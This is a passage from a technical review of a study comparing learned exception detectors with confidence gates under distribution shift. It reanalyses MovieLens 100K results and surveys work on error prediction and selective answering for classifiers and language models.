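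To separate the causes, Nieboer and colleagues recommend calculating what the AUC would be on the new inputs if the model were right. This means simulating outcomes from the model's own probabilities and computing the AUC on those outcomes. In the simulation with the narrower spread, this benchmark was 0.88 to 0.89, close to the observed 0.88, so the mix explained the fall. In the other simulation, the observed AUC was 0.92, below the benchmark of 0.96, which indicated a problem with the model. For the occasional viewers, the benchmark is 0.5, so an observed AUC of 0.5 is no evidence that the detector is out of date.

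A detector can also remain effective under covariate shift. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained base models on data with most members of certain groups removed, then gradually put those groups back. Their error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but caught about the same share of large errors after the shift as before it.

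All this assumes that the old data included the same kinds of inputs as the new data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of concept shift doesn't work for new kinds of inputs, because there is no old relation to compare with the new one. For example, every viewer in the training data has rated at least one film, so the old ratings can't show how often the base model makes large errors for viewers who have rated none. A detector has to extrapolate for those viewers.

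### More exceptions of the same kind

Label shift has the opposite effect from covariate shift. For a detector, the classes are exceptions and ordinary cases, so under label shift exceptions become more common but look the same as before. The detector still catches the same share of exceptions and wrongly flags the same share of ordinary cases, and van Amsterdam proves that its AUC doesn't change.

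The counts do change. Take a detector that catches 50% of exceptions and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary cases, and let exceptions rise from 5% to 14%, the same rise that Doku measured on later film ratings:

| Per 1,000 inputs | 5% exceptions | 14% exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions caught | 25 | 70 |
| Exceptions missed | 25 | 70 |
| False alarms | 190 | 172 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 11.6% | 28.9% |
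| Share of unflagged cases that are exceptions | 3.2% | 9.2% |

The service now relies on almost three times as many bad predictions, even though precision more than doubles. The number of flags gives little warning of this, since it rises only from 215 to 242.

Precision also falls when exceptions become rarer. In an example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the AUC is 0.934 in two groups of patients, but precision is 94.4% in the group where half have the condition and 47.2% in the group where 5% do. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector whose precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets but was 18.3% on a third, where positives were much rarer. That is close to the 17.7% predicted using Bayes' rule and the third dataset's share of positives. Anyone who quotes a detector's precision should therefore also say how common exceptions were.

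The detector's probabilities need adjusting too. The odds of an exception have risen from 5:95 to 14:86, a factor of about 3.1, and under label shift every case's odds rise by the same factor. A case that the detector scores at 10% now has a true risk of about 26%. To flag every case with a risk above 10%, the service should lower its alarm level to about 3.5% on the detector's old scale.

If the change is label shift, the share of inputs flagged gives an estimate of the new exception rate without new ratings. That share is 20% plus 0.3 times the exception rate, so a flagged share of 24.2% implies 14% exceptions. A precise estimate takes a lot of data. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the flagged share is about 1.4 percentage points, which becomes about 4.5 points in the estimated exception rate.

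Label shift in the star ratings doesn't imply label shift in the exception labels. If the service buys a batch of bad films, one-star ratings become more common, and more of the exceptions will be films the base model overrated. A detector that is better at catching overrated films than underrated ones will then catch a larger share of exceptions, and its AUC will change.

### Changed tastes

Of the three, only concept shift changes *e*(*x*) through the viewers themselves, and it can do so without any of them changing their minds. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) shows that if an unobserved cause becomes more or less common, the relation between the outcome and the observed inputs can change, even though the full mechanism stays the same. Doku's *g* can work this way.

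Suppose viewers give a certain kind of comedy a 5 when they watch it with friends and a 2 when they watch it alone, and the service doesn't know whether they are alone. In the training data, 90% watched with friends, so the base model predicts the average, 4.7. Documentaries get a 4 from 80% of viewers and a 1 from the rest, whether they watch alone or with friends, and the model predicts 3.4. The cutoff is 1.5 stars, and the two kinds of film get equal numbers of ratings. Then more people start watching alone, and their share of comedy viewers rises from 10% to 60%.

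| | Comedies | Documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Exceptions before the change | 10% | 20% |
| Exceptions after the change | 60% | 20% |

A detector trained on the old data ranks documentaries as riskier, which was correct before the change but is now wrong. Its AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.29, which is worse than chance. Changing the alarm level can't fix this because the detector ranks cases in the wrong order.

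This kind of concept shift is probably common in recommendation and other work with tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes it to missing variables and hidden causes, and contrasts tabular data with images, which people label the same way wherever they come from. A hidden cause can also affect the inputs. If people who watch alone also choose different films, the mix of inputs changes along with *e*(*x*).

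With some labelled new data, one can measure how much each change contributes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average loss into two parts. To do the same for exceptions, one averages the old *e*(*x*) over the new inputs. The difference between this average and the old exception rate is due to the new mix, and the rest of the change in the rate is due to the changed relation. When occasional viewers replaced regular ones, the mix accounted for all of the rise from 5% to 14%. In the comedy example, the changed relation accounts for all of the rise in the exception rate from 15% to 40%.

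### A new model or a new cutoff

Retraining the model can also change exception labels, even if every viewer's rating stays the same. Suppose the service in the ten-rating example retrains its base model, and the new model predicts 2.4 for D instead of 3.9 and 3.2 for C instead of 4.6. The other predictions don't change. The average error falls slightly, from 0.78 to 0.77 stars. But D is no longer an exception, and C now is, with an error of 1.8 stars. The old detector gave C one of its lowest scores. If the detector's scores stay the same, its AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.53.

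*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that an old classifier got right and a new one gets wrong. Accuracy figures don't show how many cases have changed. According to *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), the share of inputs on which two models disagree can be as large as the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 80% accurate could therefore disagree on as many as 40% of inputs, or on none if they make exactly the same mistakes.

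The model and the task often change together. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, trained monitors to predict when a robot arm would fail, using recordings of robots running four different control models. The monitors' average AUC was 0.62 on the task they had trained on, but 0.536, close to chance, after a switch to another task that also came with a retrained control model. When the monitors refitted their last layer after each run, using only whether the run had succeeded, the AUC after the switch was 0.656. The experiment can't separate the effect of the new task from that of the new control model.

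Changing the cutoff has a similar effect. If the cutoff for the ten ratings is lowered from 1.5 stars to 0.85, J becomes a third exception. The detector had given J a high score, so the detector's AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.86, even though the predictions and errors are the same. Doku keeps the cutoff from the training data when testing on new data. If Doku had recomputed the 95th percentile on the new errors, 5% of cases would have been exceptions by definition, and the exception rate would not have shown the rise in large errors.

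A confidence gate that takes its scores from the base model's own probabilities gets new scores automatically when the model is retrained, whereas the exception detector needs a new set of errors to learn from. A gate that uses the number of past ratings doesn't have this advantage, because its scores don't depend on the base model.

### Gates depend on the same relation

Doku's remedy is to gate on confidence instead of predicting exceptions. A gate needs no exception labels, but Doku's theorem is about selective accuracy, which depends on which predictions count as correct. For star ratings, a prediction is "correct" if its error is within some tolerance. If that tolerance equals the exception cutoff, "correct" means "not an exception". Conditions C1 and C2 are about which predictions are correct, so if exception labels are unstable, the conditions are too.

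Rabanser and Papernot explain that an ideal gate ranks inputs by the probability that the model's prediction is correct for each one, and that this probability changes when the relation between input and outcome changes.

In the comedy example, suppose the base model outputs a probability for each star rating, and the gate's confidence is the total probability of the ratings within 1.5 stars of the prediction. This gate uses no second model or residuals. Confidence is 90% for comedies and 80% for documentaries. Keeping only the comedies raises accuracy from 85% to 90% before the change, but lowers it from 60% to 40% afterward. The gate fails in the same way as the detector because both are based on the same old ratings.

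Gates can also fail under covariate shift. As Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs more severely, the gap between the gate and a perfect ranking widened. They also found a gap from shift on cancer images from a different hospital system.

Doku's explanation of why gates fail over time is much the same as the case against detectors. Doku found that updating the gate's thresholds on recent ratings did not help, and concluded that drift "scrambles the uncertainty ranking itself". Doku proposes using better features, which a detector can also use.

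Whether a score still works after a change therefore depends on whether the features it relies on still track error. The number of ratings a film has should still track structural uncertainty, since a film with three ratings is hard to predict whatever viewers' current tastes are. But the number of ratings contains no information about who is watching alone, so a comedy with 10,000 ratings gets high confidence even if they all date from before the change. If the service starts to record whether people watch alone, either strategy can use that. Every comedy watched alone was an exception before the change and still is, so adding this feature to *x* turns the concept shift into a covariate shift and makes *e*(*x*) stable again.

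A gate that uses a raw count is based on the assumption, made in advance, that more ratings mean smaller errors. A trained detector learns from past errors how much each feature matters, and what it learns may later stop being true. A raw count avoids that risk, but it can't learn anything useful from past errors. On Doku's later film ratings, a confidence score trained on residuals gave a steadier gate than the count did.

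## The film-rating experiment and what it shows

That comparison comes from Doku's experiment on MovieLens 100K, the only experiment in which Doku tests an exception detector. The dataset is public and contains 100,000 star ratings. According to RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 100k Details*, 943 people rated 1,682 films between 20 September 1997 and 22 April 1998.

### The setup

The base model is a matrix factorization. It describes each viewer by ten numbers, *u*, and each film by ten numbers, *v*. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, written *u* · *v*. The standard way to find these numbers is to minimise

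sum of (rating − *u* · *v*)² + *λ* · (sum of all squared *u* and *v* values)

The first term is the error on the training ratings. The second penalises large numbers, which limits how closely the model can fit individual ratings. Doku sets *λ* to 0.1 and runs 20 rounds of alternating least squares. Each round solves for the viewers' numbers with the films' numbers fixed, then does the reverse.

Doku divides the ratings in three ways. The temporal split trains on earlier ratings and tests on 20,000 later ones. The cold-user split holds out every rating by certain viewers, and the cold-item split holds out every rating of certain films, so the model has no data on them. The exception label and the logistic-regression detector are as described earlier. RMSE in the table is root-mean-square error, in stars.

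| Split | Base model's test RMSE | Exceptions, training | Exceptions, test | Detector's AUC, training | Detector's AUC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 1.027 | 5.0% | 14.0% | 0.711 | 0.624 |
| Cold-user | 1.057 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.708 | 0.613 |
| Cold-item | 1.068 | 5.0% | 15.8% | 0.701 | 0.606 |

The detector kept more than half of its margin over chance on all three splits. The margin fell by 41% on the temporal split, from 0.211 to 0.124, and by 46% and 47% on the other two. Doku therefore overstates the fall in concluding that the detector "loses most of its discriminative power under shift".

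### Overfitting or shift

The bigger problem is that the training figures come from the same ratings that Doku fitted the base model to, whereas the test ratings are both unseen and from a new distribution. Doku attributes the whole fall to the change in distribution, but reports no test on unseen ratings from the old distribution.

Fitting ten numbers for each of 943 viewers and 1,682 films would mean fitting 26,250 numbers to 80,000 training ratings, or about one number for every three ratings. *Harnessing Structures in Big Data via Guaranteed Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2018) tested three algorithms of this general kind on MovieLens data. Training error generally fell as the models used more numbers per viewer and film, but test error was lowest with five or fewer. Doku's use of ten could therefore lead to overfitting, although a strong enough penalty would prevent it.

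The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much overfitting contributes to the rise in exceptions. If errors are normally distributed around zero, an RMSE of 1.027 and an exception rate of 14% on the temporal split imply a cutoff of about 1.5 stars. For only 5% of training errors to exceed that cutoff, the training RMSE must be about 0.77. RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 100k benchmark results* lists an RMSE of 0.922 for a similar factorization on randomly held-out ratings, where there is no shift. At that RMSE, about 10% of errors would exceed 1.5 stars, so overfitting alone could account for roughly five points of the nine-point rise. Real errors aren't exactly normal, and Doku's model may not match the benchmark. But if its RMSE on unshifted ratings is higher than 0.922, overfitting explains even more of the rise.

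Doku also compares the training and test residuals with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. On all three splits, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two sets of residuals have the same distribution. With this many ratings, it would also do so for an overfitted model with no shift.

Larger errors can also lower the AUC without any change in which ratings are riskiest. Suppose half of all ratings are fairly predictable and half are not, and the detector can tell the two kinds apart perfectly. The cutoff is 1.5 stars, and all errors are a third larger on new ratings than on training ratings:

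| | Training ratings | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of errors, predictable kind | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation of errors, unpredictable kind | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Exception rate | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Detector's AUC | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The detector still ranks the two kinds correctly, but its AUC falls by 0.04 because predictions for more of the predictable ratings are now off by over 1.5 stars. This fall is nearly half the one on Doku's temporal split, where exceptions rose by a similar amount. The example's numbers are invented, but they show why a fixed cutoff makes the two AUCs hard to compare.

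The detector itself probably did not overfit, since it has only a few coefficients and had about 4,000 exceptions to learn from. The risk is that it learned accurately from residuals that were misleadingly small for films with few ratings. It would then misjudge those films on any new ratings, whether or not the distribution has shifted.

Doku also converted ratings and predictions into likes and dislikes, and the choice of threshold changed which error was more common. On the temporal split, a threshold of 3.5 stars produced 1.28 false likes for every missed like. A threshold of 4 stars produced 0.13 with the same predictions. Doku rightly calls the direction of error "a labeling artifact".

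### Did viewers' tastes change?

Doku treats the temporal split as contextual uncertainty, in which viewers' preferences change. That is doubtful, because most people don't use MovieLens long enough for their tastes to change. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, studied viewers who joined and finished between 2015 and 2018. Nearly half gave all their ratings in one day, and over 85% finished within five days. Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026), in *SplitLight*, found that the median viewer was active for only about an hour in two other MovieLens datasets, one of them from the early 2000s. If someone rates everything in an hour, those ratings will almost always fall on the same side of a temporal split, so a change in that person's tastes across the split can't explain the model's errors.

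The viewers do change over time. When Volodkevich and colleagues split the 20-million-rating version of MovieLens by time, 82.6% of the test viewers had no ratings in the training data. MovieLens 100K has the same pattern. Splitting it at the start of 1998 puts 47,116 ratings after the cut, and only 5,835 of them (12%) involve a viewer and a film that both have earlier ratings.

Doku's split comes later than that. The paper doesn't give its share of new viewers, but the baseline results are indirect evidence of it. On random splits, according to RecSysWiki, predicting each viewer's own average gives an RMSE of 1.044, much better than the 1.126 from predicting the average of all ratings. On Doku's temporal split, the viewer's average does slightly worse than the overall average (1.126 against 1.119), as would be expected if most test viewers had no past ratings to average.

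The temporal split therefore seems to be largely another cold-user split. On this split, the count-based gate's confidence score is the smaller of the viewer's and the film's rating counts. New viewers have no ratings, so every prediction for them scores zero, however many ratings the film has. On the cold-user split, Doku avoided this problem by using the film's count alone, and the gate worked. If more than a quarter of the temporal test ratings come from new viewers, a gate that drops the lowest-scoring quarter of predictions drops an arbitrary subset of those tied at zero.

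So the gate may have failed on later ratings because of how Doku combined the two counts, not because of drift. Using the film's count for new viewers on this split too would test that explanation. But ties can't fully explain the failure, because an arbitrary choice should leave the error about the same, and in Doku's test it rose.

### Both strategies on one measure

Doku's main comparison uses two different measures, AUC for the exception detector and the RMSE of the kept predictions for the gates. However, Doku also tests several trained error predictors as gates. The table shows the results on the temporal split of using each score to drop the least trusted quarter of predictions. The last column can be calculated from the others, because the mean squared error of all predictions is 0.75 times that of the kept ones plus 0.25 times that of the dropped ones.

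| Score | RMSE, all | RMSE after dropping 10% | RMSE after dropping 25% | RMSE of the dropped 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 | 1.02 |
| Count of ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 1.00 |
| Trained on residuals | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 | 1.06 |
| Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 | 1.09 |
| Trained, recency only | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 | 1.05 |
| Trained, counts and recency, logistic regression | 1.027 | 1.035 | 1.043 | 0.98 |
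| Trained, counts and recency, boosted trees | 1.027 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 1.01 |

The score trained on residuals, in effect an exception detector, beat the count. The count did worse than random, because the quarter of predictions it ranked as least reliable had smaller errors than the rest. Ensemble disagreement did best, so these results don't favour exception detection over gating in general. Even this score separated good predictions from bad only weakly, with an RMSE of 1.00 for the predictions it kept and 1.09 for those it dropped.

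The last three rows come from a test of whether information about time would help. Doku trained models to predict which errors would be above the median, a much lower cutoff than the 95th percentile. The recency features are the time since the viewer last rated a film, the time since the film was last rated, and how fast ratings were arriving. With only these features, the error fell to 1.018. Adding counts made the results worse than random.

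Doku argues that counts mislead under drift because they make predictions for a well-observed viewer and film look safe even if the viewer's preferences have changed. As evidence, Doku notes that the smaller of the two counts was the most important feature in the boosted trees, with an importance of 0.43. But feature importance doesn't show whether the trees rated predictions as more or less reliable when the count was high. If the trees were trained on the base model's errors on its own training data, they may have rated predictions with few ratings behind them as more reliable, which is the opposite of what Doku suggests.

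The score trained on residuals may have avoided this problem because it also used the base model's output. A predicted rating can help predict the error, since errors are likely to be smaller for a film that nearly everyone gives a 5. Doku doesn't report which features the score relied on, so this is only a guess.

#### How much could be chance

Doku gives no error bars for these figures. If errors are normal and independent, dropping a random quarter of 20,000 predictions changes the RMSE by an amount with a standard deviation of about 0.003. The RMSE of Doku's random control ranges from 1.024 to 1.028, which is consistent with this estimate. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because errors for the same viewer tend to be related. The ratings are also noisy. In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, Jasberg (2017) found that people give the same item different ratings when asked again,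 and argued that some of the top rankings in that film-prediction contest could be due to chance.

By that standard, the ensemble's improvement of 0.023 is very unlikely to be chance. The gap of 0.019 between the residual-trained score and the count is also unlikely to be chance. The count's own increase of 0.008 is less certain.

Doku's preferred summary, the number of "violations", is much less reliable. A violation is any step at which dropping more predictions raises the RMSE. The count-based gate and the random control each had three violations in five steps, so Doku says that counts did no better than random. But a rise of 0.001 counts the same as a rise of 0.007. On the cold-item split, Doku dismisses a violation of 0.0001 as noise. The ensemble's only violation, of 0.001 or 0.002, is also within the noise, yet Doku takes it as evidence that ensembles "do not fully restore monotonicity".

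### New viewers and new films

The cold-user split gives Doku's best support for a gate based on counts. Dropping the predictions for films with the fewest ratings cut the RMSE from 1.057 to 1.012:

| Share dropped | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-user RMSE | 1.057 | 1.034 | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.015 | 1.012 |
| Cold-item RMSE | 1.068 | 1.067 | 1.063 | 1.063 | 1.062 | 1.062 |

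About half of the cold-user gain came from the first 5% of predictions, whose RMSE must have been about 1.4. The largest errors were on films the model had hardly any data about, as expected with structural uncertainty.

On the cold-item split, the gate used the number of ratings each viewer had given, and the error fell by only 0.006, about twice what random dropping would typically produce. Doku counts both this split and the cold-user split as successes. Doku's rank-correlation check would not have predicted these results. The correlation between count and accuracy was 0.061 on the cold-user split, 0.015 on the cold-item split and 0.043 on the temporal split. Any correlation threshold low enough to pass the cold-item gate would also pass the temporal gate, which failed.

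Doku measures the error only on the predictions the gate keeps, but the film service also needs a fallback for the ones it drops. On the cold-item split, the obvious fallback is the viewer's average rating. Its RMSE over all the test ratings is 1.039, lower than the 1.062 the gate reaches after dropping its worst quarter, so the service would do better to override the base model on every new film. For new viewers, the film's average is also slightly better than the base model, at 1.051 compared with 1.057.

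Doku acknowledges that these averages perform better but says the factorization is needed for confidence scores. On these splits, however, the confidence scores are counts of ratings, which don't require a factorization.

### The failed recalibration

Doku divided the temporal split's 20,000 test ratings, in order, into four blocks of 5,000 to test whether updating the gate on recent ratings would help. For each block after the first, the method uses the previous block to measure accuracy in each confidence band, merges any bands that are in the wrong order, and resets the threshold. The base model and the counts stay the same. The table gives the RMSE when both gates drop 15% of predictions.

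| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1.030 | 1.015 | 1.016 | 1.047 | 1.027 |
| Static gate | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.020 | 1.040 | 1.028 |
| Recalibrated gate | 1.042 | 1.025 | 1.020 | 1.040 | 1.032 |

Doku concludes that recalibration made things worse by 0.004 on average and calls the first block "the clearest failure". But the first block has no earlier block to recalibrate from, and Doku writes that it uses the static mapping, so the two gates should be identical there. Instead, the recalibrated gate's RMSE is 0.015 higher, and it has five violations where the static gate has one. Either the method did something else in the first block, or the code or the table contains a mistake.

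Without that block, the two gates perform almost the same. Over the other three blocks, the average RMSE is 1.029 for the static gate and 1.028 for the recalibrated one, and the violations total ten and nine, respectively.

Recalibration could hardly have made a difference. Both gates drop the same share of predictions, so moving the threshold changes nothing, and the recalibrated gate can only drop different predictions where it has merged bands. Doku is right that new thresholds can't add information that the counts lack. But that would be true of any poor score, with or without drift, so the failure is not evidence that tastes changed. The errors without a gate don't suggest steady drift either, since they are lower in the second and third blocks than in the first, and higher only in the fourth.

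### The missing control

A fairly simple experiment could separate overfitting from shift. GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens, distributes MovieLens 100K with five splits into 80% training and 20% test ratings, the same proportions as in Doku's temporal split. One would fit the same base model and detector on each training part, keep the cutoff set from the training errors, and measure the detector's AUC on the test part. If the AUC were near 0.62, overfitting and the larger errors that come with it would explain almost all of the fall. If it stayed near 0.71, shift would be the cause.

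Another worthwhile experiment would be to train the detector on out-of-sample residuals, collected as described earlier, and then test it on later ratings. Doku's poor results may not apply to a detector trained this way.

Reporting the temporal results separately for returning and new viewers would help show whether tastes changed, since only returning viewers can have changed their minds between training and test. Error bars should come from resampling whole viewers instead of single ratings, so that one prolific viewer with unusual tastes can't make a result look more certain than it is.

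Doku also acknowledges that most of the evidence that gates fail under drift comes from this one temporal split, and that all the tests use past data, with no randomised experiment on live users. As of December 2026, Doku doesn't appear to have published a revised version, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment.

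## Other tests of trained error predictors on shifted data

Doku compares the exception detector's AUC before and after a shift. A deployer choosing between the two strategies needs to know whether the detector still does better than the base model's own confidence after the shift. If both get worse, the detector may still be the better choice. Doku couldn't make this comparison because a matrix factorization outputs a rating without a confidence score. Classifiers and language models do provide one, and several studies allow it to be compared with a second model's error predictions on new data.

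All of these studies change the questions or images while keeping the right answer to each one the same. The changes therefore resemble covariate shift, often with kinds of input that were missing from the training data. These studies can't show what happens when viewers' tastes change.

### Questions from an unfamiliar source

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, as the base model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as questions about news articles. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those in each of the other datasets.

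The usual confidence score is the model's top probability, often called softmax confidence. Kamath and colleagues compared this score with an error predictor, a random forest trained to predict whether BERT's answer was correct. Its seven inputs were the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained one version only on held-out SQuAD questions and another on the same number of questions, half of them from a second dataset that was always different from the one used to test it.

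| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The version trained only on SQuAD is the closest parallel to Doku's detector because its training data had no examples of the new kind of question. At 80% accuracy, its coverage was still 5.4 percentage points higher than that of softmax confidence. Adding the second dataset to the training data raised coverage by another 2.4 points, even though the new test questions came from a third dataset.

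Softmax confidence did badly because the same score corresponded to different accuracy on different sources. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others. A confidence gate treats these answers alike, as it did the weekend and weekday viewings that all scored 0.8. The error predictor could partly distinguish the sources by passage length, because some datasets have much longer passages than others.

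When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from a new dataset, the predictor had almost no advantage over softmax confidence. Such a predictor is therefore most useful when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed. If a service's inputs have all changed in the same way, softmax confidence may rank them about as well.

Kamath and colleagues also removed inputs from the better version of the predictor:

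| Inputs | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven | 56.1% |
| Without answer length | 55.7% |
| Without passage length | 51.7% |
| Without BERT's probabilities | 24.6% |

Without BERT's probabilities, the predictor covered only about half as many questions as softmax confidence alone. It was useful for correcting the model's confidence but would have been a poor replacement for it. The deferral rule that did well on rare image classes also used the base model's probabilities as an input, whereas Doku's film detector had no equivalent input.

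A score that needed no training did about as well as the error predictor but took more computation. Kamath and colleagues ran BERT 30 times on each question, switching off random parts of the network each time, and averaged the probability of its answer. The average covered 57.5% of the questions at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the error predictor. Giving the predictor the results of those runs as inputs raised its coverage to 60.0%.

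Adding the labelled questions from the second dataset to BERT's own training data, with softmax confidence as the gate, gave 51.8% coverage, which was lower than using them to train the error predictor. But when the extra questions came from the same dataset as the new test questions, retraining BERT worked better, which is another reason to try improving the base model first.

### Probes trained on one dataset or several

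More recent studies often train probes on a language model's internal activations. Cho, Wu and colleagues (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026) trained probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They tested the probes on three other datasets, covering science, common sense and fact-checking. For comparison, they also trained probes on three datasets at a time and tested them on one left out of training. The table gives AUCs for four of the eight models.

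| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on new datasets | Trained on three datasets, tested on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Across all eight models, the probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the new datasets. Training on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. It barely helped the three GPT-2 models, whose averages stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

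A probe can also do very well on one dataset by learning something that doesn't help on others. On HaluEval, which Cho and colleagues left out of these averages, probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98, even for the smallest GPT-2, whose own probe had an AUC of only 0.58 on science questions. A model that weak is unlikely to recognise nearly every right answer, so the probe may have learned how HaluEval's wrong answers are written.

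The probe transferred better when it had fewer input features. For Qwen2-7B, reducing the 3,584 activations to five combinations of them before training raised the AUC on each new dataset by 0.10 to 0.14.

Even so, the improved probes did not beat the model's own confidence on the new datasets. Cho and colleagues also asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as a confidence score. This score had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.95 on the three new datasets, while the probe trained on several datasets averaged 0.91. These figures come from separate experiments, so the small difference may not mean much.

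TruthfulQA gave the opposite result. The model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while a classifier trained on its activations reached 0.93. A second model can add the most here because the questions target misconceptions that models tend to repeat confidently. But the classifier was trained and tested on the same dataset, so this result does not measure performance under shift.

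The answers in these experiments also came from the datasets, not from the models. The probes therefore learned to recognise wrong answers in general, which may differ from predicting a model's own mistakes.

#### Forecasts of a model's own success

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained probes on models' own mistakes. Each probe used a model's activations on a question, before the model answered, to predict what share of 100 attempts would be correct. For each of three models, they trained one probe on each of seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven. The datasets covered factual questions, mathematics and general exams.

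They measured the average squared difference between the forecast and the actual success rate, a version of the Brier score for which lower is better. They also asked each model to state the probability that it would answer the question correctly. Their scores make it possible to count how often the probe's forecast was better than the model's:

| Model | Probe better, same dataset | Probe better, different dataset |
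|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 7 of 7 | 28 of 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 7 | 23 of 42 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 of 7 | 1 of 42 |

For the first two models, the probe always beat the model's confidence on the dataset it was trained on, but only a little over half the time on others. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe usually lost even without a shift, because that model's stated confidence was already good. Whether a trained predictor beats the model's confidence thus depends as much on how good that confidence is as on the predictor.

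Some of the worst failures came from forecasts that assumed the wrong overall success rate. gpt-oss-20b is right 96% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 4% of the time on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. A probe trained on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA, where lower is better. Forecasting 96% for every question would have scored 0.85. This kind of error greatly worsens the Brier score but doesn't affect AUC. A gate that accepts any question with a forecast above 90% could accept nearly all of SimpleQA.

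Training on a mixture prevented the most extreme errors. A probe trained on both GSM8K and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, scored 0.07 on SimpleQA for the same model. Across all three models and the five datasets the probe hadn't been trained on, it beat both single-dataset probes in 8 of 15 cases and lost to both in 5. So mixing is a sensible precaution when nobody knows what the new data will look like, but it won't always give the best predictor. For gpt-oss-20b, the mixed probe still did worse than the model's stated confidence on four of the five new datasets.

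### Inputs that keep their meaning

An error predictor can transfer only if its inputs still indicate errors on the new data. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained error predictors for 41 language models using only a numerical summary of each question's text, without the model's activations, answer or confidence. The predictors were trained on questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Even on other MMLU-Pro questions, most were close to useless, and the best had AUCs of about 0.7.

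Pacchiardi and colleagues then tried the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. For each pair of a model and an assessor, they measured the largest share of questions the pair could accept while keeping accuracy above a target. The best pairs were different from those on MMLU-Pro and accepted smaller shares. The drop doesn't measure the assessors alone, because the share also depends on how accurate the language model is on the new questions. The researchers also didn't compare the assessors with the models' own confidence.

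Still, one would expect predictors trained on these inputs to transfer poorly, because a summary of a question's text mostly captures its topic and wording. Knowing that a model often fails on tax law helps predict its errors on other tax questions, but it helps little in predicting how the model will do on a logic puzzle.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tests a probe with a more stable input. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words at random, adds distracting text and ends with a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. Models often give the wrong action, even when a probe can recover the right one from their activations. The probe is trained on the right answers rather than the model's errors, so using it to predict errors requires comparing its answer with the model's.

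If the probe chooses an action with a confidence of 0.9, the error score is +0.9 if the model gives the same action and −0.9 if it gives a different one. In tests of 16 models on data without a shift, this score had an average AUC 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs. The probe's confidence without the comparison of actions gave no measurable improvement (0.003).

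Ravulapalli and colleagues then kept the probes fixed and changed the prompts for six models, using new nouns and actions, new distracting text, and a different amount of distraction.

| Prompts | Average advantage over the model's confidence (AUC) | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| One change | 0.100 | 6 of 6 under each change |
| Two changes at once | 0.074 | 5 of 6 under each combination |

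The probe kept most of its advantage under a single change, except on OLMoE-1B-7B, where its advantage was smallest to begin with (0.018). On that model, the probe did worse than the model's confidence under two changes, by 0.081 and 0.149.

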